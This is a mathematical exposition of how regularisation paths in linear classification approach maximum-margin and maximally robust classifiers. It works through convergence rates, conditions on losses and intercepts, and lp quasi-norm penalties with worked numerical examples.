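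w₁ exp(w₁) = 1/(2λ) and 2w₂ exp(2w₂) = 2/λ

The maximum-margin direction is (2, 1), where the second weight is half the first, and the largest margin is 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. Solving the equations gives:

| λ | Weights | Second weight ÷ first | Margin | Gap | Bound, (log 2)/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | (1.33, 1.10) | 0.83 | 0.769 | 0.125 | 0.402 |
| 10⁻³ | (4.67, 2.92) | 0.62 | 0.848 | 0.046 | 0.126 |
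| 10⁻⁶ | (10.75, 6.01) | 0.56 | 0.873 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| 10⁻¹² | (23.77, 12.55) | 0.53 | 0.884 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The gap is 30% to 40% of the bound in every row. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/R, so no bound that holds for all separable data can shrink faster.

Capping the norm directly avoids the conversion from λ to R. *Mirror Descent Maximizes Generalized Margin and Can Be Implemented Efficiently* (Sun, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) defines the path this way, minimising the loss subject to ‖w‖ₚ ≤ B and letting B go to infinity. The gap for the exponential loss is then at most (log n)/B. The parameter is a more reasonable size (460 rather than 10⁻²⁰⁰), but the problem is still numerically difficult because the solver has to distinguish losses of around exp(−460).

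### Published rates

*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) proves a sharper result for the l2 path. For a single task and almost all separable datasets, w(λ) equals log(1/λ) times the minimum-norm solution, plus an error of order log log(1/λ). The error in direction is therefore at most of order log log(1/λ)/log(1/λ). In the example above, at λ = 10⁻⁶, the leading term is (13.8, 6.9) and the actual weights are (10.75, 6.01). These differ mostly in length, which is why the direction converges a little faster than the general rate.

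*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) finds the same pattern in the case it analyses. One component of the weights, of size u, grows without bound at a speed set by the balance between λu and exp(−γu). The other components converge to finite values, so their share of the total shrinks like 1/u.

Gradient descent without a penalty converges about as slowly, with the number of steps t in the role of 1/λ. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the weights grow like log t, with an error of order log log t. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) gives a rate of log log t/log t for convergence in direction. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) explains the resemblance by proving that gradient descent converges in direction if and only if the l2 path does, and to the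 same direction. Apidopoulos and colleagues list faster methods, including gradient descent with varying step sizes, whose margin gap shrinks like (log t)/√t. Their own algorithm, which lowers λ at every step while solving the dual of the hinge problem, has an error that shrinks geometrically, which is possible because its target is a finite vector.

A tiny λ also makes the penalised problem harder to solve. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that, with an l2 penalty, the minimiser is unique and finite for every positive λ, but gradient descent with a standard small step size needs a number of steps proportional to 1/λ. Larger step sizes reduce this to 1/√λ when λ is small compared with 1/n. Even then, squaring λ to halve the margin bound also squares the 1/√λ factor.

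Wei and colleagues guarantee a fraction of the largest margin, γ, without taking λ to zero. In an appendix (Theorem C.2), they consider a linear classifier with penalty λ‖w‖ʳ, where λ is only polynomially small in n. If the weights bring the penalised logistic loss to within a factor α ≤ 2 of its minimum, the margin is at least γ/(10α^(1/r)). With the plain norm (r = 1), this bound is a tenth of γ for an exact minimiser and a twentieth for weights with twice the optimal objective.

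The inequalities for the exponential loss show why a polynomially small λ is enough for a constant fraction. If λ = γ/nᶜ, an exact minimiser has at least

(c − 1) log n / (1 + c log n)

of the largest margin, which is close to 1 − 1/c when n is large. The numerical example above, with λ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 100, is the case c = 3. The factor of 10 in Wei and colleagues' theorem is therefore pessimistic for exactly solved linear problems, but their theorem tolerates imperfect optimisation and covers a much wider class of models.

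### From the limit to the most robust classifier

Faghri and colleagues combine the limit theorem with duality, which makes the margin in the penalty's norm equal to the robust radius against attacks measured in the dual norm. If the data are separable and the loss satisfies the theorem's conditions, then as the penalty vanishes, the classifier approaches one with the largest robust radius on the training set.

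If several directions share the largest margin, w(λ)/‖w(λ)‖ might in principle keep moving between them, but the robust radius still converges because all the limit points have the same robust radius.

The main practical advantage over adversarial training is that the user doesn't have to choose ε, because the method finds the largest radius itself. The user still has to choose λ, but it only needs to be small. The rates above also apply to the robust radius, because it equals the margin. For the exponential loss with n = 100, γ = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the classifier has at least 62% of the largest robust radius. With the hinge loss and λ below γ/n, it has the full radius.

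The corollary covers two classes, but Rosset and colleagues also prove a version of the limit theorem for more classes, each with its own weight vector. The margin is then the smallest lead of the true class over any other, divided by the norm of all the weights together. For a given lead, the perturbation needed to change the prediction from one class to another depends only on the difference between those two classes' weight vectors. For an lp penalty, the triangle inequality still guarantees a robust radius of at least the margin divided by 2^(1−1/p), but the classifier with the largest margin need not have the largest radius.

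Faghri and colleagues encountered the slow convergence to the limit in experiments on random data with 100 features. Their l1-penalised classifiers had slightly smaller margins than the exact solutions from a convex solver. They attributed this gap to numerical errors, which prevented training with very small regularisation coefficients. The smallest value in their search was 10⁻⁷.

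## The conditions on the data, the loss and the bias

The limit theorem assumes separable data and a loss that satisfies the tail condition. The limit is a single classifier only if the maximum-margin classifier is unique, and the maximised margin equals the robust radius only if the norm excludes the intercept (the bias). Without these conditions, a vanishing penalty can lead to a much less robust classifier.

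### Losses that fall too slowly

Faghri and colleagues restate the theorem for any non-increasing loss and leave out the tail condition. In that form it is false. Rosset and colleagues themselves list C(m) = 1/m as a loss that doesn't maximise the margin, even though it is convex and falls steadily to zero for positive m. (For m ≤ 0, treat the loss as infinite.)

To see what goes wrong, write the weights as a length R times a direction u. Every label times score is then R times its value for u, so the total loss is

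Σᵢ 1/(R yᵢ u·xᵢ) = (1/R) Σᵢ 1/(yᵢ u·xᵢ)

The direction that minimises this sum is the same for every R. Lowering λ makes the weights longer, but they never turn.

Take eight copies of the point (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1), all with label +1 and no intercept. With the squared l2 penalty, the objective is 8/w₁ + 1/w₂ + λ(w₁² + w₂²), which is smallest at w₁³ = 4/λ and w₂³ = 1/(2λ). So w₁ is twice w₂ at every λ. The direction (2, 1) has margin 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, whereas the maximum-margin direction (1, 1) has 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The classifier therefore has only 63% of the best l2 radius, and no choice of λ improves it. The exponential loss on the same data behaves differently:

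| λ | 1/m loss: w₁ ÷ w₂ | Margin | Exponential loss: w₁ ÷ w₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.00 | 0.447 | 1.38 | 0.588 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.00 | 0.447 | 1.18 | 0.647 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.00 | 0.447 | 1.08 | 0.678 |

With the exponential loss, eight copies of a point have the same effect as lowering its score by log 8 ≈ 2.1, since 8 exp(−w₁) = exp(−(w₁ − log 8)). This offset matters less as the weights grow. With the loss 1/m, eight copies have the same effect as dividing the score by 8, which matters equally however large the weights are.

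The damage also depends on the penalty. On these nine points, an l1 penalty gives w₁ ÷ w₂ = √8 and an l-infinity radius of 0.26, while the best possible radius is 0.5. An l-infinity penalty happens to give the right answer, (1, 1), at every λ.

With more data points, the margin at the end of the penalty path can fall much further below the largest margin. For the loss m⁻ᵇ, *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* constructs datasets of n points whose largest l2 margin stays constant while the margin at the end of the path shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)), or 1/√n for the loss 1/m. The paper also proves a lower bound for any convex loss that strictly decreases to zero. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the l2 path converges in direction, the limit has margin at least γ²/(2n), where γ is the largest margin. The limit therefore still separates the data, though possibly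 with a very small margin.

The l2 path can even fail to converge in direction. The same paper constructs a convex, strictly decreasing loss that switches between exp(−m) and 1/m infinitely often, at points chosen so that the path's direction oscillates forever.

Faghri and colleagues seem to have misread an appendix to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which they cite for the claim that the theorem's condition on the loss is weaker than strict monotonicity. The appendix shows that the tail condition is weaker than a much stronger assumption, under which the slope of the loss falls faster than any power of m. Their robustness result holds for their examples, the exponential and logistic losses, because these satisfy both conditions.

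### Is the tail condition necessary?

Rosset and colleagues conjectured that the tail condition is necessary as well as sufficient for convex losses that tend to zero. Nacson and colleagues found a similar divide for gradient descent without a penalty, where losses with polynomial tails can fail to converge to the maximum margin. Nacson and colleagues left open whether the tail condition implies the assumption they used.

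For the l2 penalty, a variant of the duplicated-points example proves the conjecture. Let g(m) be the rate at which the loss falls at m. Since the loss is convex, g never increases. Suppose the loss stays positive and the tail condition fails.

1. There are then constants ρ < 1 and M such that g(ρs) ≤ M g(s) for arbitrarily large s. Otherwise g(ρs)/g(s) would go to infinity for every ρ < 1, and integrating g from s onwards would give the tail condition.
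2. Take N copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so that the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1). Turn the weights slightly towards (1, 0) while keeping their length fixed, so that w₁ rises and w₂ falls but w₂ stays above ρw₁.
3. Choose the length so that w₁ = s after the turn. The loss on the single point then rises at most M times as fast, per unit of weight, as the loss on each copy falls. If N is large enough compared with M, the turn lowers the total loss.

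So at arbitrarily large lengths, a fixed tilted direction has a lower loss than every direction close to (1, 1), and the path can't converge to the maximum margin. The remaining case is convex losses that reach zero. If they first reach zero at a positive m, as the hinge loss does, they satisfy the tail condition automatically. If they are zero for every positive m, the penalised solution has all weights equal to zero.

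The boundary between losses that reach the maximum margin and those that don't lies very close to polynomial decay. Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, compare 1/m, which equals exp(−log m), with exp(−(log m)^(1+ε)), which reaches the maximum margin for every ε > 0.

A loss can pass the test and still be impractical. With nine data points, the proof of the limit theorem guarantees that the larger margin gives the lower loss once the tail ratio exceeds 9. For two margins that differ by 10%, the exponential loss reaches that ratio when the smallest value of label times score is about 22, while exp(−(log m)²) needs a value of about 36,000.

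### Data that no linear classifier separates

When the training data are not separable, no linear classifier has a positive robust radius on the whole training set, because at least one point is on the wrong side of the boundary or on it. If the logistic loss cannot keep falling forever along any direction of the weights, it has a finite minimiser, and the penalised solutions tend to it as λ goes to zero. This limit is the ordinary logistic regression solution, which balances the losses of all the points and does not maximise a distance to the boundary.

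Many datasets are partly separable, and *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* splits them into two parts. A point belongs to the separable part if some weight direction gives it a strictly correct score without putting any other point on the wrong side, and the remaining points form the non-separable part. For smooth, strictly convex losses such as the logistic loss, the component of the weights in the span of the non-separable inputs converges to a finite vector. If the separable part isn't empty, the rest of the weight vector grows without bound.

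The classifier becomes less robust on the non-separable part of the data. The scores there stay bounded while the norm of the weights goes to infinity, so even correctly classified points end up arbitrarily close to the decision boundary.

For example, suppose the data contain four copies of (1, 0), three labelled +1 and one labelled −1, and the point (0, 1) labelled +1. As λ → 0, the first weight tends to log 3 ≈ 1.10, which matches the three-to-one split in the labels, while the second grows without limit. With the total logistic loss and the squared l2 penalty, the three correctly labelled copies are 0.60 from the boundary at λ = 0.1 but only 0.10 from it at λ = 10⁻⁶. Because of one mislabelled duplicate, a smaller λ makes this classifier less robust, contrary to the usual advice.

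Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's robustness result for support vector machines does cover non-separable data, but not in this limit.

### Ties between maximum-margin classifiers

The maximum-margin classifier is unique for l2 because the minimum-norm problem can use the squared norm, which is strongly convex, as Apidopoulos and colleagues note. It is also unique for the other lp norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity, because their unit balls are round. The l1 and l-infinity balls have flat faces that can touch the set of allowed weights at more than one point, so the solution may not be unique.

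Suppose a linear classifier without an intercept is trained on only two points, (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. The constraint is w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) satisfies it with an l1 norm of 1. All these classifiers have the largest possible l-infinity radius, 1, but their l2 radius ranges from 1 at the ends of the segment to 1.41 in the middle, and their l1 radius from 1 to 2. The penalised problem doesn't distinguish between them at any λ, since the loss and the penalty are both constant along such a segment. Faghri and colleagues assume for simplicity that the penalised problem has a unique solution, which isn't true in this example.

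So in a tie, the theorem guarantees nothing about robustness to other attacks, although the robust radius against the matching attack still converges. The tied classifiers can also label new inputs differently. In the example, the classifiers at the two ends of the segment assign different labels to (3, −1).

When several classifiers attain the maximum margin, the loss sometimes determines which of them the norm-capped path approaches. Nacson and colleagues show this in their paper on lexicographic margins, adapting an argument from the boosting paper by Rosset and colleagues. With the exponential loss, every limit of the path maximises the smallest product of label and score, then the second smallest among the classifiers still tied, and so on. This maximises the distance to the boundary for the most vulnerable training point first, then for the next most vulnerable.

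Unlike the exponential loss, the hinge loss does not distinguish between maximum-margin solutions. Consider the points (1, 0) and (2, 1), both with label +1, and an l-infinity penalty. Every weight vector (1, w₂) with w₂ between −1 and 1 has the largest margin. The exponential loss selects (1, 1), which puts the second point as far from the boundary as possible. The hinge loss is zero for all of these vectors, so they all remain solutions at small λ.

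Exact ties need coincidences in the data. They are common with binary features or counts and unlikely with continuous measurements.

### Penalising the intercept

The norm in the robust radius excludes the intercept b, whereas the limit theorem counts b as one of the weights. Faghri and colleagues suggest resolving this mismatch by adding a constant feature to the inputs or subtracting the mean from the data, but in general neither is enough.

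Take a single feature, with x = −1 labelled −1 and x = 5 labelled +1. The most robust threshold is the midpoint, 2, with a radius of 3. If a constant feature equal to 1 carries the intercept, a vanishing l2 penalty minimises

w² + b² subject to w − b ≥ 1 and 5w + b ≥ 1

The solution is w = 1/2, b = −1/2, which puts the threshold at 1 and gives a radius of 2. The midpoint classifier has w = 1/3 and b = −2/3, so its w² + b² is 5/9, slightly more than the solution's 1/2. Leaving b out of the penalty makes the midpoint classifier the solution again.

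The penalised intercept gives the best protection against an attacker who can also change the constant feature. No such attacker exists, and defending against one can leave the radius arbitrarily far below the best achievable. If the positive point moves from 5 to 99, the threshold stays at 1 and the radius at 2, although a threshold of 49 would give a radius of 50.

An l1 penalty on both w and b does even worse on the original two points. All thresholds from 0 to 2 tie, and the exponential loss breaks the tie in favour of w = 1, b = 0. This puts the threshold at 0 and gives a radius of 1, the worst of the tied options. How well the tie-breaking rule works therefore depends on the norm used to measure the margin.

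A larger constant weakens the effect, as *Dual coordinate solvers for large-scale structural SVMs* (2013) points out. If the constant is v instead of 1, the l2 threshold in the example is v² until v reaches √2, and exactly 2 after that. The value of v needed depends on the data, and with the positive point at 99 it is at least 7.

Subtracting the mean works for the two original points because their mean is also their midpoint. Adding two more copies of x = 5 moves the mean to 3.5. A classifier without an intercept on the centred data then has its threshold at 3.5, only 1.5 from the positive points. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) explains why no such preprocessing step is reliable. The correct offset depends on the support vectors, the training points closest to the boundary, which are unknown until the problem has been solved.

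A related problem arises when a real feature barely varies in the training data. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) finds that gradient training with the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss or its multi-class version) becomes more likely to give a poor margin as the training points occupy a smaller subspace. For intuition, suppose the constant feature in the two-point example is an actual pixel that equals 1 in every training image, and the classifier has no other intercept. The l2 solution still gives that pixel a weight of −1/2, but an attacker can now change the pixel, which reduces the radius from 2 to 1.41.

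The simplest remedy is to penalise only w. *Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* (2013) describes this form of the support vector machine, in which b appears in the hinge loss but not in the penalty. The proof of the limit theorem still holds as long as both labels occur. For the loss to tend to zero, the gap between the scores of the two classes must grow without bound. Changing b shifts all scores equally, so the gap can grow without bound only if the norm of w does too. The proof then compares classifiers of equal norm as before, with the best intercept for each.

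If the training method has to penalise every parameter, Nacson and colleagues' paper on lexicographic margins gives a workaround for the l2 norm, which is to write the score as w·x + b². An intercept of size B then adds only B to the squared norm, while w adds the square of its length, so the intercept's share of the penalty becomes negligible as the weights grow. The intercept b² cannot be negative, but replacing it with b₁² − b₂² allows both signs.

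### More than two classes

With K classes, the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In their multi-class theorem, Rosset and colleagues penalise λ Σₖ ‖w⁽ᵏ⁾‖ₚᵖ, where w⁽ᵏ⁾ is the weight vector of class k, and let the loss depend on the K − 1 leads of the true class over the others. The loss must treat the other classes symmetrically and decrease in each lead. It must also satisfy a version of the tail condition, under which a slightly smaller lead over one class makes the loss infinitely larger in ratio, whatever the other leads are, as long as none of them is below the full margin. Every limit point of the normalised solutions then maximises

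minᵢ min over k ≠ yᵢ of xᵢ·(w⁽ʸⁱ⁾ − w⁽ᵏ⁾), subject to Σₖ ‖w⁽ᵏ⁾‖ₚᵖ = 1

Multi-class logistic regression meets the conditions, and so does a support vector machine that sums one hinge loss per wrong class. With two classes, the optimal weight vectors are negatives of each other, and the result reduces to the earlier theorem.

The robust radius instead divides the lead over class k by the dual norm of the single difference w⁽ʸⁱ⁾ − w⁽ᵏ⁾, so with three or more classes, maximising it can give a different classifier.

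Put one training point in each of three classes, at (1, 0), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and use an l2 penalty without intercepts. The maximum-margin weights are proportional to (2/3, 0), (−1/3, 1/2) and (−1/3, −1/2). Now shrink the two values of ±1/2 to ±0.1:

| Second coordinates of the weights | Multi-class margin | l2 robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/2, −1/2 | **0.926** | 0.894 |
| 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.241 | **0.995** |

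The change cuts both the lead between the second and third classes and the difference between their weight vectors to a fifth, so the boundary between them doesn't move. The boundaries around the first class rotate to face its point more directly. The margin falls by almost three quarters, while the radius rises by 11%. A vanishing penalty would select the first row.

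## Penalties with p below one and the limit theorem

The limit theorem holds for lp penalties with p between 0 and 1, although the published versions exclude them. As λ goes to zero, the classifiers that minimise loss plus penalty still approach the largest lp margin. Rosset and colleagues require p to be at least 1 so that the penalty is convex. Faghri and colleagues extend the theorem to general norms but exclude these penalties on the grounds that the proof needs convexity. The proof works without convexity, but the lack of it matters for training because the penalised problem can have many local minima.

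### The quasi-norm and its ball

For p between 0 and 1, the lp formula, ‖w‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), still scales like a norm, so doubling w doubles ‖w‖ₚ. But it breaks the triangle inequality, which requires the size of a sum to be at most the sum of the sizes. At p = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, while their sum (1, 1) has size (1 + 1)² = 4. A weaker inequality does hold:

‖u + v‖ₚ ≤ 2^(1/p − 1) (‖u‖ₚ + ‖v‖ₚ)

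This makes ‖·‖ₚ a quasi-norm. At p = 1/2 the extra factor is 2, which the example above needs in full.

In two dimensions, the unit ball at p = 1/2 is a four-pointed star. It has the same corners as the l1 diamond, at distance 1 along each axis, but its sides curve inwards and cross the diagonal at (1/4, 1/4) instead of (1/2, 1/2). The midpoint between the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) has size 2, which puts it outside the ball, so the ball isn't convex.

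Penalising a different power of ‖w‖ₚ doesn't make the penalty convex when p < 1. Unser (2026), in *Quasi-norms on $\mathbb{R}^d$*, proves that a power of a continuous quasi-norm can be convex only if the quasi-norm satisfies the triangle inequality, which ‖w‖ₚ violates for these p.

### Checking the 2003 proof

Here is what each step of the original proof requires, and why it still holds for p below 1.

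1. The weights of size 1 must form a closed and bounded set, so that a limit point exists. This set is still closed, since ‖w‖ₚ is continuous, and still bounded, since ‖w‖₁ ≤ ‖w‖ₚ.
2. For losses that never reach zero, the size of w(λ) must go to infinity. The argument for this needs only scaling.
3. Two classifiers of equal size must have equal penalties, so that only their losses matter. They do, whatever p is.
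4. The margin must change continuously with direction. This follows from the continuity of the scores.
5. For losses that reach zero, such as the hinge loss, shrinking a classifier must lower its penalty. Again this is just scaling.

The proof never adds two weight vectors, so it doesn't need the triangle inequality. Therefore, for p between 0 and 1 as well, every limit point of the normalised global minimisers has the largest lp margin if the data are separable and the loss satisfies the tail condition. This conclusion comes from checking the proof, not from a published theorem about lp-penalised linear classifiers.

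The limit theorem also extends beyond the lp family to continuous quasi-norms. The five steps of its proof require only that the penalty be continuous, absolutely homogeneous, and positive everywhere except at zero. Unser shows that the functions with these properties are exactly the continuous quasi-norms.

Rosset and colleagues use convexity only in a corollary to their multi-class theorem. They apply Jensen's inequality to show that, with two classes and a weight vector for each, the two optimal vectors are negatives of each other. This is false for p below 1. Suppose the vectors must differ by 1 in some coordinate. Splitting the difference into 1/2 and −1/2 gives a penalty of 2 × (1/2)ᵖ, or 1.41 at p = 1/2, while using 1 and 0 gives a penalty of only 1. But the smallest penalty for a difference of w is then Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ, so the resulting classifier still has the largest lp margin.

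The rate of convergence for the average exponential loss also survives, with a slightly weaker constant. The bound of (log n)/R on the margin gap comes from an equal-size comparison, so it holds for the penalty λ‖w‖ₚ with p below 1. The lower bound on R, the size of the solution, did use the triangle inequality. Comparing the values of the objective instead gives

Rγ(λ) ≥ log(γ/(nλ)) − log(1 + log(γ/λ))

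With n = 100, γ = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁶, this guarantees that R is at least 6.5, whereas a true norm would guarantee 9.2. R still grows like log(1/λ)/γ.

### The same limit from a diagonal network

There is a second way to reach the result, which uses only an ordinary l2 penalty. In a diagonal linear network of depth L, each feature passes through its own chain of L weights, and the network adds up the results. If the weights for feature j are u₁ⱼ, u₂ⱼ, and so on up to layer L, the score is

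Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, where wⱼ is the product of the L weights for feature j

The network is therefore just a linear classifier written in a different way. Suppose we penalise the sum of the squares of all the individual weights, the usual form of weight decay. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,

(1/L) Σₗ uₗⱼ² ≥ (Πₗ uₗⱼ²)^(1/L) = |wⱼ|^(2/L)

with equality exactly when all L weights in the chain have the same absolute value. The cheapest way to produce the product weights w therefore has a penalty of

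L Σⱼ |wⱼ|^(2/L)

For example, at depth 4, setting all four factors to 1/2 gives a product weight of 1/16 with the smallest possible sum of squares, 4 × 1/4 = 1. The factors 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/4 give the same product, but their squares sum to 2.125.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves this formula. Depth 2 gives an l1 penalty, depth 3 gives p = 2/3, and depth 4 gives p = 1/2. Depth alone does not lower p, however, because the paper finds that a fully connected linear network with one output has a penalty of L‖w‖₂^(2/L), which ranks classifiers in the same order as the l2 norm at every depth.

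The limit theorem of Wei and colleagues covers the diagonal network, because multiplying all its weights by c multiplies the score by c^L. The theorem implies that the global minimisers of the penalised logistic loss approach the largest value of

(smallest label times score) / ‖u‖₂^L

When the factors in each chain are equal in absolute value, ‖u‖₂^L is L^(L/2) times ‖w‖ₚ, with p = 2/L. The network's normalised margin is therefore the lp margin of w divided by L^(L/2), so maximising one maximises the other.

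A change of variables extends the theorem to the remaining values of p between 0 and 1. Let vⱼ have the same sign as wⱼ and absolute value |wⱼ|ᵖ. The lp penalty on w becomes an l1 penalty on v, and the score becomes a continuous function of v that scales by c^(1/p) when v scales by c. The theorem then applies with the l1 norm, and the maximised margin is again the lp margin of w.

Published results on linear networks agree with this. Gunasekar and colleagues note that minimising the l2 norm of a network's weights, subject to label times score being at least 1, has the same global minimisers as minimising the implied cost on the product weights. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) describes the same effect for networks with several outputs, where the l2 penalty on a fully connected network of depth L becomes a quasi-norm penalty with p = 2/L on the singular values of the overall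 weight matrix. That cost is non-convex for every L above 2.

### An example with three local optima

Multiply each training input by its label, so that a classifier is right when its weights have a positive product with the result. Suppose this gives the two points (3, 1) and (1, 3). The original data might be (3, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. With no intercept, the minimum-norm problem is to minimise ‖w‖ₚ subject to

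3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1

The candidate solutions are (1, 0), (1/4, 1/4) and (0, 1), the corners of the allowed region with non-negative weights. Negative weights only increase the penalty needed to satisfy the constraints. The l1 solution is (1/4, 1/4), or (1/2, 1/2) when scaled to l1 norm 1.

For general p, the direction (1, 1) has margin 4/2^(1/p), while (1, 0) and (0, 1) always have margin 1.

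| Network depth L | p = 2/L | Margin of (1, 1) | Margin of (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | **2.00** | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2/3 | **1.41** | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1/2 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0.71 | **1.00** |
| 6 | 1/3 | 0.50 | **1.00** |

For p between 1/2 and 1, the equal weights win, as they do for l1. All three candidates tie at p = 1/2, and below that, the classifiers with a single non-zero weight win.

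All three are local optima for every p below 1, and only their ranking changes. Moving from (1, 0) along the edge of the allowed region towards (1/4, 1/4) gives the weights (1 − 3t, t). At p = 1, the penalty is 1 − 2t and falls immediately. At p = 2/3, the penalty is (1 − 3t)^(2/3) + t^(2/3), which rises from 1 to 1.036 at t = 1/30, then falls to 0.794 at (1/4, 1/4). An algorithm that only moves downhill would stay at (1, 0), even though the global optimum has a margin 41% larger.

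The global minimiser can also jump as λ falls. With p = 2/3, the total exponential loss and the penalty λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ, the best weights just above λ = 0.47 are about (1.44, 0) and (0, 1.44), which tie. Just below λ = 0.47, the best weights are about (0.59, 0.59). An algorithm that follows the solution by lowering λ in small steps would stay close to a sparse local minimum after the jump, because the equal weights are far away.

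At p = 1/2, the exponential loss breaks the tie in favour of the two sparse candidates. When all three candidates are scaled to size 1, the smallest value of label times score is 1 for each, but the second value is 3 for the sparse candidates and 1 for the equal weights. The lexicographic rule of Nacson and colleagues, applied to the diagonal network of depth 4, favours the larger second value. The global minimisers therefore approach (1, 0) and (0, 1). These two remain tied at every λ by symmetry, so there is no single limiting direction.

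Sun and colleagues use an averaging argument to show that the maximum-margin vector is unique for p strictly between 1 and infinity. If there were two, their average would have at least the same margin and, because the norm is strictly convex, a norm below 1. Rescaling the average to norm 1 would then give a larger margin than either vector has. With p below 1, the average can be larger than either vector, as the midpoint of two adjacent corners of the star shows.

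Ties take a simpler form than with l1. In a region where no weight changes sign, Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ is strictly concave, so any point inside an allowed segment has a larger penalty than at least one of the segment's ends. Every solution of the minimum-norm problem is therefore a corner of the allowed set within such a region. There are finitely many corners, and with n training points each has at most n non-zero weights. An l1 penalty guarantees only that some solution is this sparse. In the earlier example with the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), every classifier on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) was an l1 solution, but for p below 1 only the two ends are solutions.

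Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, use the same kind of concavity for networks with one hidden layer that fit their training data exactly. They prove that every dataset has a threshold for p below which the smallest lp penalty gives a network with the fewest non-zero parameters among its active neurons. In the two-point example, the threshold is 1/2. For networks with a single input, they also prove that every lp solution with p below 1 is an l1 solution. The two-point example shows that this doesn't hold for linear classifiers, since for p below 1/2 the winning classifiers have only half the largest l1 margin.

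### Why weights get stuck at zero

Take the penalty λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ with p below 1 and suppose that, near w = 0, changing any one weight lowers the loss at a rate of at most G. Moving wⱼ away from zero then saves at most G|wⱼ| in loss and costs λ|wⱼ|ᵖ in penalty. The cost is larger whenever

|wⱼ| < (λ/G)^(1/(1−p))

So w = 0 is a local minimum for every λ above 0. This classifier gives every input a score of zero, so it is useless. The minimum may attract only a tiny neighbourhood, since the bound is one millionth at p = 1/2 and λ/G = 0.001. Ordinary random starting weights would usually lie outside that neighbourhood, but an algorithm that starts at exactly zero and accepts only small steps that improve the objective would never leave.

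The same calculation applies to a single weight when the others are non-zero. For any subset of the features, the best classifier that uses only that subset is therefore a local minimum of the full problem, because giving any other feature a small weight always raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss. With d features there are 2ᵈ subsets, about a million for d = 20, although several subsets can lead to the same classifier.

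These local minima can have much smaller margins than the global one. Consider a single training point (10, 1) with label +1, the exponential loss, p = 1/2 and λ = 0.001:

| Feature used | Weights | Loss plus penalty | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.99, 0) | 0.0010 | **10** |
| Second | (0, 8.68) | 0.0031 | 1 |

At the second solution the loss is already so low, about 0.00017, that any change to the first weight alone, small or large, would add more to the penalty than it would take off the loss. Lowering λ doesn't change this, because the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to λ. Replacing 10 with a larger number makes the local minimum even worse by comparison. Both classifiers label the training point correctly with almost no loss, so the problem can't be detected from the training loss.

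In the diagonal network, the l2 penalty is smooth, but zero is still a local minimum when the depth L is 3 or more. When all L weights for a feature are close to zero, with typical size a, they change the score by an amount proportional to a^L, while their penalty is proportional to a². The penalty therefore dominates near zero for L of 3 or more. At depth 2, the two effects are of the same order, and the weights can grow away from zero if λ is small enough and they are not exactly zero.

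### What training finds

Most training algorithms change the weights locally, so a theorem about global minimisers doesn't describe their results when the problem has other stationary points. Gunasekar and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they studied gradient descent, with the exponential loss and no explicit penalty, on linear convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the input. These networks behave like diagonal networks after a Fourier transform, so the relevant quantity is the lp size, with p = 2/L, of the Fourier coefficients of the overall weights.

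At depth 2, they prove that gradient descent approaches the classifier with the largest margin in the l1 norm of those coefficients, assuming among other things that the loss goes to zero and the weights converge in direction. At greater depths, they describe the corresponding minimum-norm problem as non-convex and intractable. There they prove only that the limit is a first-order stationary point, where no small move within the constraints changes the objective to first order.

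Stationarity is a weak guarantee for p below 1. At a stationary point, some non-negative combination of the training points closest to the boundary, each multiplied by its label, must match the slope of the penalty. For l1, the combination must match the slope exactly in every coordinate with a non-zero weight and lie between −1 and 1 in every other coordinate. For p below 1, the combination can take any value in the coordinates with zero weight.

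In the two-point example, the classifier (1, 0) is a stationary point for p below 1 but not for l1. Only the point (1, 3) is at the margin. Matching the l1 slope in the first coordinate requires multiplying this point by 1, which leaves 3 in the second coordinate, outside the range l1 allows. For p below 1, the second coordinate can take any value.

Training the layers of a network separately adds stationary points. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that a stationary point in the network's weights can correspond to product weights that satisfy the constraints but have no other special property. This can happen even at depth 2, where the implied l1 penalty is convex. In the two-point example, suppose both network weights for the second feature start at exactly zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so neither moves, and gradient descent converges to the direction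 (1, 0), whose l1 margin is half the maximum.

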